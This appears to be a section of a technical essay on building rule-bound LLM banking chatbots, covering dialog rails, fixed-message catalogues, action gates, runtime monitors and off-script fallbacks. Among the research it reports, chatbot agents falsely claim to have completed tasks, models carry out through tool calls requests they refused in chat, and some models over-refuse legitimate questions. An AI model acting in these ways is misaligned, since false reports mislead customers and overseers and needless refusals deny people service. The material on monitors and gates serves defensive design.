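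*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes such a system for debt-collection calls in Thailand. Thai law requires the collector to give their own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed, but forbids disclosing the debt to unrelated people, so the order of the call matters as much as the wording. An LLM reads the procedure and the conversation, then picks one or more numbered entries from a catalogue that the creditor has approved. A separate program turns the numbers into sentences and fills in details such as the amount from the creditor's records. The bot can make a threat only if the catalogue contains one, and lawyers can review the whole catalogue.

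Each creditor's procedure is in a file called a FlowSpec. A typical FlowSpec has 15 states (points in the call), 7 tools the model can use, 35 rules and 57 catalogue entries. Each state lists the messages it permits, the tools that must run, and the next state for each thing the caller might do. A tool can also have conditions, such as requiring the caller to confirm their name before the model can look up the account.

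The researchers wanted one small model that could follow a new creditor's procedure without retraining. They started with eight basic procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls such as appointment reminders, and generated 340 variants with different tool names, limits and phrasings. They withheld one basic procedure and all its variants, which left 297 for training. A program then ran these procedures with simulated callers to produce 2,506 training conversations.

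The program renumbered and reordered the catalogue for every conversation. The request for the caller's name might be number 12 in one conversation and 40 in the next, so the model had to read the entries instead of memorizing their numbers. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to produce the right tool calls, including the one that selects messages. Training took about five hours on one graphics processor.

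The model was tested on four new procedures. Three were related to procedures in the training data, and the fourth came from the withheld group. A scenario counted as passed only if the model passed every check in it.

| Check | Related, untrained | Related, trained | Withheld, untrained | Withheld, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen messages allowed | 79/83 | 86/86 | 71/71 | 71/71 |
| Required messages sent | 79/86 | 86/86 | 67/71 | 71/71 |
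| Required tools called | 42/53 | 53/53 | 45/63 | 60/63 |
| Right outcome recorded | 11/22 | 22/22 | 11/21 | 18/21 |
| Scenarios passed | 7/22 | 22/22 | 8/21 | 18/21 |

Even the untrained model nearly always chose messages that the procedure allowed. It failed mostly at calling the required tools and recording how the call had ended, and training improved these most. Training raised the number of scenarios passed from 15 to 40 out of 43, and none that the untrained model had passed got worse. An untrained model with 27 billion parameters passed 37, so a bank that can run a larger model may need little or no training. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues needed a small model because their clients keep the data on their own premises, where the model has to run on a single 40 GB processor.

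The test was small, and its callers followed fixed scripts in text, without speech-recognition errors. Two runs with the same model at temperature 0 passed 8 and 9 of the same 21 scenarios, so a difference of one means little. The check on allowed messages also has a gap. It looks at whether each message is allowed somewhere on the path that the call took, so it could miss an allowed message sent at the wrong moment. (The researchers checked the order of required messages separately and found no errors.)

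Timing is the main remaining risk, because an approved sentence can still be illegal if the wrong person hears it. In about 1% of the generated conversations, a faulty repair step disclosed the balance to a caller whose identity the system had not verified. The researchers found 11 defects in the procedures and the material generated from them. In one state, the software had merged several alternative phrasings into a single reply. Another defect put internal data from the generator in a field meant for customers in 441 of 970 recorded calls. The automatic scores did not reveal that defect because the tests came from the same specification.

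### What fixed wording costs

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues did not judge the phrasing of the calls, and no real callers took part, so their study can't show whether people find a catalogue-based bot unnatural. Some problems are still predictable. A customer who asks the same question twice may get the same sentence twice, and someone who writes "I was just robbed and my card is gone" gets the same "Which card have you lost?" as someone who left a wallet at home. Alternative wordings reduce the repetition, but they don't cover details the developer didn't foresee.

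A bank could let the model write `ask which card`, where an awkward or overlong question does little damage, and use fixed texts for `confirm card blocked`, `report balance` and `refuse unverified request`. Combining model-written and fixed text in one reply is riskier. If the model writes a sympathetic sentence before the fixed confirmation, it can repeat the refund promise there.

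## What the script guarantees while the conversation follows it

A dialog rail guarantees a step only under certain conditions. If the software gives a customer's message the right canonical form, a flow is waiting for that form, and the next line is an action or a fixed text, then the bot does what the developer wrote. Rebedea and colleagues describe flows as rules that "the LLM should always follow", but this holds only once those conditions are met. In the lost-card flow, they depend on different parts of the system:

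| Condition | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The message gets the right form | The accuracy of the LLM or the embedding match |
| A flow is waiting for that form | The flow engine, and the forms of earlier messages |
| No flow with a higher priority offers another step | The script |
| The next line is an action or a fixed text | The script |
| The action does what its name suggests | The bank's own code and systems |

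The flow engine is ordinary code, so it always handles the same form in the same state the same way. But its state depends on what it has received so far, so each customer message on the way to `block_card` is another chance for a recognition error. A developer can check the two conditions about the script by reading it. The last condition is easy to forget; the lost-card flow, for example, never tests `$blocked`.

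### Which promises code can keep

Suppose the bank promises that its bot never blocks a card before an identity check has succeeded, and that a customer who has lost a card gets it blocked. Computer scientists call the first promise a safety property (something bad never happens) and the second a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

The bank can keep the safety promise whatever form the model writes, but the lost-card flow alone isn't enough, because the model can also propose `block_card` outside that flow. If a customer writes "freeze everything now" and the model records this as `request card freeze`, no flow fits, and the events could continue like this:

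```
UserIntent                     request card freeze
StartInternalSystemAction      generate_next_step
InternalSystemActionFinished   generate_next_step
StartInternalSystemAction      block_card
```

The bot has now started to block a card without checking who is asking. An identity check inside the action prevents this, because every route has to pass it. In this sketch, the functions that begin with `bank` are invented:

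```
async def block_card(context):
    session = bank.current_session(context)
    card = bank.card_named_by_customer(context)
    if not bank.recently_verified(session, card):
        return False
    return bank.block(card)
```

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, identifies when such a gate prevents every unsafe effect. All effects must pass through the gate. The gate must handle one request at a time, so that it judges each one against what has actually happened so far. It must reject every unsafe request, and the action must not go ahead if the gate rejects it or fails. The proof is that nothing unsafe has happened at the start, a rejected request changes nothing, and an accepted request is safe, so the history stays safe after every step.

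Each condition corresponds to a mistake the bank could make. If another program can call the bank's blocking function directly, the gate doesn't cover that route. If the session expires between the check and the block, the block relies on an outdated check. If the code treats no answer from the identity service as a yes, the gate lets requests through unverified whenever the service is down.

The gate also needs evidence that the model can't supply. Ferrando points out that a model's claim that someone has approved an action isn't evidence of approval. Similarly, a customer's message saying "I've already verified" isn't evidence of verification. The evidence must also be for the right case. In one of Ferrando's tests, a program could send a report only after approval for the same incident. With the incident numbers available, the gate blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones.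 Without them, it allowed a report on one incident because someone had approved another. `recently_verified` therefore takes the card as well as the session, so that a customer who has proved their own identity can't block someone else's card.

Gates of this kind also work when a model chooses every action. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised compliance with a set of customer-service rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

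The bank can also close the extra route by turning off model-generated steps, or it can check each call with an execution rail. Turning off generated steps doesn't help if a colleague later writes a flow that calls `block_card` without the identity check, so the check inside the action is still worth having.

Even a perfect gate doesn't prevent every wrong block. The customer whose card was declined in Spain is a real customer, so they will pass the identity check. If the software has wrongly recorded `report lost card`, the bot blocks a working card without breaking the safety promise. The bank could add a stricter promise that the bot never blocks a card unless the customer has pressed a button labelled "Block this card". Code can enforce this rule too, because the button sends a fixed signal that no model has to interpret. A recognition error might then lead the bot to ask the customer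 in Spain an irrelevant question or two, but not to block the card.

A gate can't ensure that the bank keeps its promise to a customer who has lost a card, because the software has to recognize the request, and the customer has to stay in the chat and pass the identity check. Gates make the promise slightly harder to keep, since a gate that closes when the identity service is down also blocks customers whose cards have been stolen. The bank needs another way to help them, such as a telephone line.

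### How errors add up over several turns

If each turn goes right with probability p, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all n turns of a conversation go right with probability pⁿ. The best next-step score that Rebedea and colleagues reported for text-davinci-003 on banking messages was 84%. The table compares this with two better bots:

| Right steps per turn | All of 2 turns | All of 6 turns | All of 10 turns |
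|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 71% | 35% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 94% | 90% |

For 95% of six-turn conversations to go right throughout, the bot would have to get about 99.1% of turns right, which is a good reason to keep flows short. The lost-card flow needs only two customer messages.

These figures illustrate the effect and don't predict how well a real bot will perform. The 84% comes from single messages without a preceding conversation. In a conversation, answers such as "my debit card" may be easier to interpret because the bot has just asked for them, or harder because they are so short.

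Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that the bot gets 95% of turns right for four fifths of its customers and only 40% for the rest, who perhaps write in a second language. The average is still 84%, but 59% of six-turn conversations have no errors, rather than the 35% expected if errors were independent. Nearly all of these conversations are with the first group, and the bank can't see from the average alone that the other customers almost never get through one without an error.

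A clarifying question can prevent some errors. Suppose the bot detects its uncertainty in half the turns it would otherwise get wrong, and asking the customer resolves 90% of those. The success rate per turn rises from 84% to 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 91.2%, and the rate over six turns rises from 35% to 58%. For a bot that starts at 95% per turn, the six-turn rate rises from 74% to 85%.

Knowing when to ask for clarification is difficult. In *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) use a statistical rule to decide. They run a trained classifier on labelled messages it hasn't seen and record, for each one, 1 minus the probability it gave to the right intent. They then choose a cutoff high enough to include, say, 97% of these scores. For a new message, the software keeps every intent whose score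 is at or below the cutoff.

With a cutoff of 0.85, for instance, the software keeps every intent with a probability of at least 0.15. If "I lost my wallet" gets 0.55 for blocking a card and 0.35 for replacing one, it keeps both and asks the customer which they want. If only one intent remains, the bot proceeds without asking. If more than seven remain, it asks the customer to rephrase. On average, the kept intents include the right one for at least 97% of messages, as long as the new messages resemble the labelled ones.

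The researchers, two of whom work at the bank ING, tested the method on several datasets. These are the results for Banking77 and for a set of about 20,000 Dutch messages from the banking industry:

| | Banking77 | Dutch banking messages |
|---|---|---|
| Promised share with the right intent kept | 97% | 90% |
| Actual share | 98% | 91% |
| Share for a rule that always settles on one intent | 93% | 70% |
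| Messages that needed no question | 73% | 25% |
| Average number of options in a question | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Messages rejected as too ambiguous | 4% | 11% |

If customers always picked the right option, the increase from 93% to 98% would raise the success rate over six turns from 65% to 89%. The real messages were much harder than the public ones. Only a quarter of them were clear enough to proceed without a question, so the increase from 70% to 91% would require asking most customers a question. Den Hengst and colleagues measured the options, not the resulting conversations, so their results don't show how often people choose correctly or give up.

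Their guarantee also covers only messages that fit one of the intents. The basic method was very poor at rejecting out-of-scope messages in CLINC150, with an F1 score of 0.07. A message about a declined card might therefore leave `report lost card` as the only remaining intent, and the bot wouldn't ask a clarifying question.

### Testing every path

The bank can test the scripted part of its bot before any customer uses it. The lost-card and balance flows each have two paths, one for a passed identity check and one for a failed check, and the politics flow has one. Five tests cover all the paths, or six once the lost-card flow also branches on `$blocked`.

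The developer can keep recognition from affecting these tests by matching with embeddings alone and sending the exact sample messages, since each sample matches itself perfectly. Stand-ins for the bank's actions can return fixed results. The same test then produces the same events every time, so any difference after a script change is worth investigating. Separate tests with real customer wording can measure recognition.

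The number of paths grows quickly with the script. Ten independent yes-or-no branches in a row make 1,024 paths. Customers can also switch between flows, because all flows are active in Colang 1.0. A customer can ask about a balance before, during or after the lost-card conversation. Testing each flow separately doesn't show whether the lost-card flow still continues if the customer asks about a balance partway through and only then names the card.

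*RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) describes several research groups' attempts to automate this work. One group used planning software to generate test conversations for a hotel-booking bot, and the tests exposed errors in intent recognition. Another method, metamorphic testing, compares the bot's answers to related messages, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to each. For example, "I lost my card" and "I've lost my card" should lead to the same step.

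Another approach is model checking, in which a program searches all the states of a simplified model of the bot for one that breaks a rule. Researchers used the model checker UPPAAL on the design of a hotel-booking bot, and developers found the effort of learning it acceptable. The search covers only the model, which has to treat the LLM's contribution as a set of possible outcomes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, considers it currently impractical to verify a whole system that contains an LLM, and recommends checking such systems while they run.

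### Monitors that watch the conversation

Runtime verification adds a separate program, the monitor, that checks events against a formal rule as they happen. In *RV4Rasa*, Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi (2023) built a monitor for Rasa bots. Gatti and colleagues then generalized the design and added a version for Dialogflow. They chose bots built on a list of intents because even these can behave unsafely.

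Their test bot helps a user plan a factory floor by adding, moving and removing objects such as robots. The monitor receives each intent with its details, and then each action that the bot chooses. For every event it returns true, false or inconclusive. If the result is false, the bot shows an error message and waits for the user. Gatti and colleagues wrote three rules:

- The user may not add an object in a position that is already taken.
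- A request such as "add a robot on the left of Robot3" is allowed only if Robot3 is on the floor.
- The classifier's confidence in each message must be above 60%.

To check the rules about objects, the monitor has to keep a record of where each object was placed and whether the user has removed it. The researchers used the Runtime Monitoring Language, whose rules can store values such as coordinates and compare them with later events. A bank could use the same feature to record which customer passed the identity check and for which card.

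Adding the monitor took little code. The Rasa version needs a 150-line file and three lines of configuration. The Dialogflow version needs a 190-line script, which generates another program of at least 150 lines to control the conversation. In a test conversation of 12 messages, the monitor made no noticeable difference to response times. Gatti and colleagues report that the monitor always worked as expected. However, their bot had only three intents, and they hadn't yet tested larger bots or many conversations at once.

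The Dialogflow version checks an action before the bot runs it, but the Rasa version can stop the bot only after a wrong action. This is because it works through Rasa's policies, which respond to actions that have already happened. The researchers accepted this limitation because it made installation simpler. It may be acceptable in a simulated factory, where the user can remove a misplaced robot, but a bank would learn about an unauthorized card block only after the customer's card had stopped working.

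A monitor can keep track of a rule by rewriting it after each event so that only the unfulfilled part remains. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) recommends this technique, called progression, partly because people can read what is left. For the bank's two promises, it would work like this:

| Event | Identity promise: what remains | Lost-card promise: what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the chat | No block until a check succeeds | Nothing due yet |
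| `report lost card` | No block until a check succeeds | A block is due |
| `check_identity` returns `True` | Nothing | A block is due |
| `block_card` returns `True` | Nothing | Nothing due |

Blocking a card before the identity check would break the identity promise immediately, and a monitor that detects the attempt in advance can prevent it. The lost-card promise never breaks at a particular moment, because the card could always be blocked later. When the customer leaves, the monitor can only report that a block is still due, and an employee could then call the customer.

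The table also shows a weakness in the identity rule, which lets one successful check allow blocks for the rest of the chat. A better rule limits how long a check stays valid. The monitor in Ferrando's experiments allows a repair to a computer system only if someone approved it within the last six recorded steps, and he notes that a real system may need a limit in minutes.

He also warns against monitors that stay in a violation state permanently after a refused attempt. If the model tries to block a card before the identity check and the gate rejects the attempt, such a monitor will also reject the valid request that follows the check. The monitor should log the failed attempt but judge the new request by the actions the system completed.

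The delay is also small here. In Ferrando's measurements, a call to a protected tool took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 with eight. These monitors did no real checking, so the figures cover only the surrounding software. Neither project includes a connection to NeMo Guardrails, so the bank would have to write one.

A monitor that receives only canonical forms can't detect recognition errors. If the software records `report lost card` for both a customer who lost a card and a customer whose card was declined, the monitor can't tell the two cases apart. Ferrando proves a more general result: if two histories are indistinguishable to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor can get both right. The 60% confidence rule helps only when the classifier's confidence is low.

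### What an auditor can learn from the event log

Some of these errors become visible afterwards, because the toolkit keeps the customer's words next to the form that the software chose. Developers can also ask for a list of the rails that ran in each turn. NVIDIA's sample log has five entries, each with one model call:

| Log entry | Time |
|---|---|
| `self check input` | 0.56 s |
| `generate user intent` | 0.43 s |
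| `generate next step` | 0.96 s |
| `generate bot message` | 0.58 s |
| `self check output` | 0.31 s |

The most useful entry for an auditor is `generate next step`, which shows that the model was asked to choose the step. The auditor can count the turns with this entry to work out how much of the conversation took place outside the written flows. If the entry appears shortly before `block_card`, the auditor should check whether the model proposed that action.

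An auditor can estimate how often the bot blocks the wrong cards by taking a random sample of blocks and reading what the customers wrote. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n blocks is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 300, this falls to 5% when r is about 1%. So 300 blocks without an error are good evidence that fewer than one in a hundred is wrong, though they don't show that the rate is zero. To find lost cards that the bot failed to block, the auditor has to read messages that got other forms, starting with the turns in which the model chose the step.

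The bank can also test new rules on old conversations. Before it limits identity checks to five minutes, it could apply the rule to last month's logs and count how many legitimate blocks the bot would have refused. Ferrando's software supports such replays without repeating the actions. The bank needs logs that record times and the results of each check, and it has to protect them because they contain what customers wrote.

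The log is weakest as evidence of what happened outside the chatbot. In NVIDIA's example, a finished action has the status `success`, but a function can finish without an error and still return `False`. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank blocked a card should compare the log with the card system's records.

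## What happens when the user leaves the script

The lost-card flow is designed for two messages from the customer, one reporting the loss and one naming the card. Customers don't know this, so they ask about something else halfway through, change an answer, or put everything into one message. Strictly, a message is off-script only if no active flow has a next step for it. Some of the messages below start another flow, but they still take the customer out of the procedure they were in.

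### Six ways to leave a flow

The examples and forms in this table are invented:

| Kind of message | Example | Form the software might record |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | "My card was declined in Spain" | `report declined card` |
| Digression | "What's my balance?" as the reply to "Which card have you lost?" | `ask balance` |
| Correction | "Sorry, I meant my credit card" | `specify card` |
| Two requests | "I've lost my card, and how much is in my account?" | `report lost card` |
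| Ambiguous | "I want to stop my card" | `report lost card` |
| Gradual drift | "Would that pay for a week in Rome?" after a balance enquiry | `ask about holiday costs` |

If an out-of-scope message doesn't start the wrong flow, it goes to the fallback, which has to handle very different needs. At a bank, one customer asks about the weather, another is stuck in Spain without a working card, and a third writes "That transfer was not mine", a claim the bank may have a legal duty to investigate.

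A digression can cause trouble after the bot has answered it. Because all flows are active in Colang 1.0, the balance flow starts and the customer gets the figure. That flow ends with `bot report balance`, and no line in the script repeats the question about the card. Even if the lost-card flow is still waiting for `specify card`, the customer may assume that the bot is dealing with the card and close the app. Digressions are even harder to handle in bots that follow a fixed graph of steps, because the developer has to draw every detour. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) criticizes several commercial tools for this. With ten questions and five possible digressions, a graph needs 50 links out and 50 back.

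A customer's correction can arrive too late. The lost-card flow checks the customer's identity and blocks the card as soon as the customer names one, so the debit card is already blocked when the customer writes "Sorry, I meant my credit card". The software may record this message as `specify card`, but it uses the same form for a first answer and a changed one, and no flow is waiting for that form any more. If the developer has left model-generated steps on, the model could answer "No problem, I've blocked your credit card" without calling `block_card`. The debit card would then be blocked, while the missing credit card would still work. Asking the customer to confirm the card before blocking it would catch most of these cases, but it would add one message to every lost-card conversation.

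When a message contains two requests, a single form can record only one of them. If a user reports a lost card and asks for their balance, missing the balance enquiry is a nuisance, but if the software records only `ask balance`, the lost card stays open. Shi and colleagues prompted their comparison systems to pick one request and tell the user that the others would follow. The flow engine can't do this from one form, because it has no record of the second request.

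An ambiguous message poses a similar problem. "I want to stop my card" could mean a temporary block or the end of the contract. The form records the software's choice but not how close the alternative was, so the software has to ask any clarifying question before it chooses a form.

Drift is the hardest to notice because every message follows naturally from the last. A customer asks what their balance is, then whether it would cover a holiday, then whether to borrow the rest, then which loan is best. By the end the bot is giving financial advice. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this pattern in small talk, where each turn can look acceptable while minor violations add up. A program that assigns one form at a time doesn't compare the conversation with its original purpose.

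Some users also try to defeat the rails deliberately, usually by making a forbidden request look like a permitted one.

### Recognizing a change of subject

In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models notice that a user has left the task, and built a dataset to train them to notice it. The researchers work at NVIDIA, which developed Colang, but they wanted developers to be able to describe the permitted conversation in ordinary English instead.

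The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo invent 60 scenarios in each of nine subject areas, such as closing a bank account, and write detailed chatbot instructions for each scenario. A model then wrote 1,080 conversations, two per scenario, that followed the instructions. It also wrote five "distractors" for each conversation, user messages meant to draw the bot away from its task. During training, the correct response to every distractor was the same short apology. They made one version of the conversations with GPT-4-Turbo and another with Mixtral, a smaller model that anyone can download.

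The banking conversations were kept out of the training data and used for testing. Two experts also wrote 100 harder distractors for 20 of these conversations, and the table gives the results for these harder distractors. Recall is the share of distractors that the model declined, and precision is the share of its refusals that were responses to distractors.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
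| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.525 | 0.945 | 0.675 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.383 | 0.883 | 0.535 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 0.161 | 1.000 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on Mixtral data | 0.810 | 0.964 | 0.885 |
| NVIDIA 43B, tuned on GPT-4 data | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.840 |
| NVIDIA 43B, tuned on Mixtral data | 0.949 | 0.803 | 0.870 |

GPT-4-Turbo answered nearly half of the distractors it should have declined. Of the two best tuned models, Llama caught 81 of the 100 distractors and wrongly refused about 3 legitimate messages, while the 43B model tuned on Mixtral data caught 95 but wrongly refused about 23 (counts calculated from percentages).

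All the models had done better on distractors written by GPT-4, most of which were abrupt. A question about the history of the Federal Reserve stands out in a conversation about a bank account. The experts' distractors stayed closer to the subject. In a conversation about closing an account, one was a question about how many pending transactions the customer had. The bot should decline under the test's rules, but a real bank would probably want it to answer, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean good service.

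The scoring may also have favored the tuned models. Sreedhar and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". The prompt gave every model the apology to use, but the tuned models had also been trained on its exact wording. A general model that steered the customer back in its own words could still have been counted as going off topic.

In one of their smaller experiments, they inserted distractors at different points in 20 conversations and counted how often each model engaged with them. Between the first turn and the ninth, the rate rose from 14% to 19% for GPT-4-Turbo, from 26% to 52% for Mixtral, from 22% to 86% for the untuned 43B model, and from 0% to 2% for the tuned version. The experiment tested single distractors rather than gradual drift, but it suggests that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation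 gets longer. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

NVIDIA later trained a separate model on the Mixtral version of the data and describes it in *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*. The model receives the developer's instructions and the whole conversation, and labels the latest user message "on-topic" or "off-topic" rather than writing a reply. *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM*, also from NVIDIA, shows how NeMo Guardrails runs it as an input rail alongside the main model. NVIDIA names the experts' 100 banking distractors as the test set but gives no score. The tuned Llama in the table is a closely related but different model.

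For the bank bot, such a model would mostly help with questions about the weather and with drift. Corrections, double requests and ambiguous messages about cards are on topic, so they pass the check and reach the dialog rails unchanged. "My card was declined in Spain" would pass too if the instructions allow questions about cards.

### What a detour does to the rest of the conversation

When a user goes off script, the bot has to answer the message well and also finish what it was doing before. Shi and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, measured both. They sorted these "out-of-workflow" messages into three kinds: the user changes or cancels a request, skips or goes back a step, or avoids the bot's question.

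In FlowAgent, a language model chooses each action and a program supervises it. The developer writes the procedure in a mixture of English and code, and lists the steps that must come before each one. To book a hospital appointment, for instance, the bot must check the hospital, then the department, then the free slots. Before the model chooses, the program identifies for it the steps that aren't allowed yet. If the model chooses one anyway, the program rejects the choice and the model tries again. When a user says "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the bot can't report a booking until it has made the booking call.

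For comparison, the researchers used ReAct, in which the model reads the procedure as text and nothing enforces it. GPT-4o-mini played the users, and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether they had achieved their main goals. The table shows the percentage of successful conversations with GPT-4o as the bot's model. In these results, ReAct's procedure is written in plain English, and the in-house data cover six real business procedures.

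| Test data | FlowAgent, ordinary | FlowAgent, with detours | ReAct, ordinary | ReAct, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 67.7 | 32.0 | 62.5 | 18.0 |
| STAR | 42.8 | 10.2 | 40.2 | 4.6 |
| SGD | 32.8 | 7.2 | 34.6 | 3.3 |

The supervised system handled detours better on all three datasets, but its success rate still fell by more than half. Shi and colleagues call the decline slight, which fits the accuracy of the bot's tool calls, whose F1 score rose slightly on two datasets and fell by 9 points on SGD. It also roughly fits sub-task completion on the in-house data, which fell from 85% to 75%, but completion fell by about 28 points on the other two datasets.

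The single turns are more revealing. With another model, Qwen2-72B, FlowAgent responded correctly to 72% of the out-of-workflow messages in the in-house data and to 68% of the ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues explain that detours often need fewer tool calls, which makes them easier to answer. Yet the same model's success over whole conversations dropped from 44% to 30% when users made detours. The bot often gave a reasonable answer to the interruption and then failed to complete the task. (On STAR, the detours were harder as single turns too.)

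The researchers also removed parts of the supervision to find out what each contributed. There, the complete system succeeded in 57% of in-house conversations with detours, compared with 32% or less in the main results. The researchers don't explain the difference, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit comes from the advice before each choice and how much from the rejections after it.

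A bank bot should store its pending question when the user interrupts, then return to it. For example, if a customer reporting a missing card asks for their balance, the bot should answer and then ask again which card is missing. A test of the bot should score both its reply to the interruption and whether the card ends up blocked.

### Refuse, ask again, hand over or let the model answer

When no flow has a next step, the bank has four basic options:

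| Fallback | What it secures | What it costs the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The bot says and does only what the bank approved | A legitimate request gets no help |
| Ask again | The same, with a second chance to find the right flow | Extra messages, wasted if no flow exists |
| Hand over to a person | Someone can deal with a request outside the script | A wait, possibly until the next working day |
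| Let the model answer | Nothing, apart from the other rails and checks | The answer may be wrong |

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which flat refusals and refusals with an explanation both changed people's ratings compared with full compliance. Flat refusals had the larger effect on all seven measures. The requests included attempts to get offensive language from a model, so bank customers with ordinary questions might react differently. Sreedhar and colleagues also tried replies that steer the user back. When a customer making an international transfer asks how banks choose security questions, the bot briefly acknowledges the question, then reminds the customer that the password reset comes first. This suits digressions better than an apology does, because it repeats the pending step.

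Asking again works when a message is ambiguous or the software has misread it. It can't help the customer in Spain, because the bot has no flow for declined cards. One attempt is reasonable, preferably with the likely meanings shown as buttons, but after that the bot should do something else.

Extra questions don't always make a conversation longer. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) tested a customer-service agent that makes additional checks before risky changes, such as altering a flight. Its conversations averaged 6.2 customer messages and 336 seconds, compared with 7.6 messages and 416 seconds without the checks. In one conversation, the agent with the checks completed the changes in seven customer messages and under seven minutes, while the agent without them needed nine messages and over 16 minutes. But these averages appear to come from selected tasks in which the checks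 had improved the result, so they don't show how the checks would affect conversation length across all of a bank's customers.

Handing the conversation to a human agent is the only fallback that can complete a request no developer foresaw. It works only if an agent is available, and one may not be when a customer loses a card at three in the morning. The bot should send the agent the conversation so far so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

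The fourth option is the most convenient for everyone as long as the answer is right. With `llm continuation` turned on, for example, the model would answer "Can I get the money back?" without a script.

### Closed or open

A closed fallback (refusing, asking again or handing the conversation over) guarantees that the bot stays within the script, but turns away people with legitimate requests. An open fallback helps more of these people, but returns control to the model where the developer has written no script. A closed fallback can reject even ordinary requests. Schneider and colleagues studied a smartwatch assistant and found that most of the clear requests it had rejected were for things it could do.

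In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can decide which off-script messages to answer when it has only a prompt and no dialog rails. They set up 21 chatbots, each with a list of permitted and forbidden behavior, and ran them on 20 models that anyone can download. Each chatbot received 50 legitimate questions in English, written by GPT-5 and checked by three people. The off-topic questions were 3,351 multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. In a second version, another model rewrote them to look as if they belonged to the chatbot's subject.

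The next table applies the English results of three models to an imaginary 900 legitimate questions, 100 plainly off-topic ones and 100 disguised ones:

| Model | Legitimate questions refused (of 900) | Off-topic questions answered (of 100) | Disguised questions answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 30 | 96 |
| Mistral 24B | 242 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 1 | 71 |

Llama behaved like an open fallback and Mistral like a closed one. Qwen avoided the dilemma when questions were as obviously off-topic as an exam question put to a booking assistant, but not when they resembled legitimate ones. The customer in Spain is much closer to the second case.

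Lei and colleagues combine the rates into one score that gives equal weight to accepting legitimate questions and refusing the rest. Mistral scores highest, at 80 out of 100, but it refuses more than a quarter of legitimate questions, so a bank would be unlikely to choose it on that score alone. In Hindi, it refused about half of them, so a bank that serves customers in several languages should test its fallback in each one. Adding a reminder to the prompt that directs the model back to its instructions improved refusals by as much as 41% for Llama 3.3. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

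Another way to resolve the dilemma is to let the fallback generate replies but not actions. The bank turns off model-generated actions, puts the identity check inside `block_card`, and lets the model chat about anything harmless. FlowAgent has this structure. Its step for answering questions outside the procedure has no preconditions, but the bot can't register an appointment until it has looked up the free slots.

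Code must block disallowed actions, because a model that refuses a request in words may still carry it out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models' answers with their tool calls on 2,304 prompts. When given tools, models made the tool call for up to 66% of the unsafe requests they had refused in chat. A bank that tests only whether its bot says no to a suspicious request could therefore miss the more dangerous error of the bot carrying it out.

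The objection to this division is that talk can do damage too. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of chatbots for patients, some agents said they had completed tasks when they had never made the tool call. This happened mostly with two Qwen3 models. Some agents based on Claude models made the booking correctly but told the patient it was for July 2 instead of July 3. If a bank bot falsely says it has blocked a card, the customer stops looking for another way to block it. Restricting the bot's actions doesn't prevent this, since the bot took no action.

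It is therefore better to divide the talk itself between the model and fixed texts. The model may explain what a PIN is or sympathize with someone whose bag was stolen. Statements about what the bot has done, what is in the account and what the bank will pay should come from fixed texts, which the bot should send only after the relevant action has succeeded. FlowAgent has a similar rule that a booking must precede the message about its result, but the rule has a loophole. The model labels its own replies, so it could label a false confirmation as an answer to a general question, a step that has no preconditions. The bank would need to check the model's output for such claims.

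The bank can also choose the fallback according to the kind of message. If a message that matches no flow contains the word "stolen" or "fraud", a person should take over at once, while a question about the weather can get a one-line refusal. An ambiguous message calls for one clarifying question. The bank can use its log of off-script messages to decide which flows to add. If fifty customers a month write about declined cards, adding a flow for declined cards means those messages no longer need a fallback.

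### When the bot's words cost money

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in the Canadian province. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The bot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

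Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found this remarkable and held that the bot was part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

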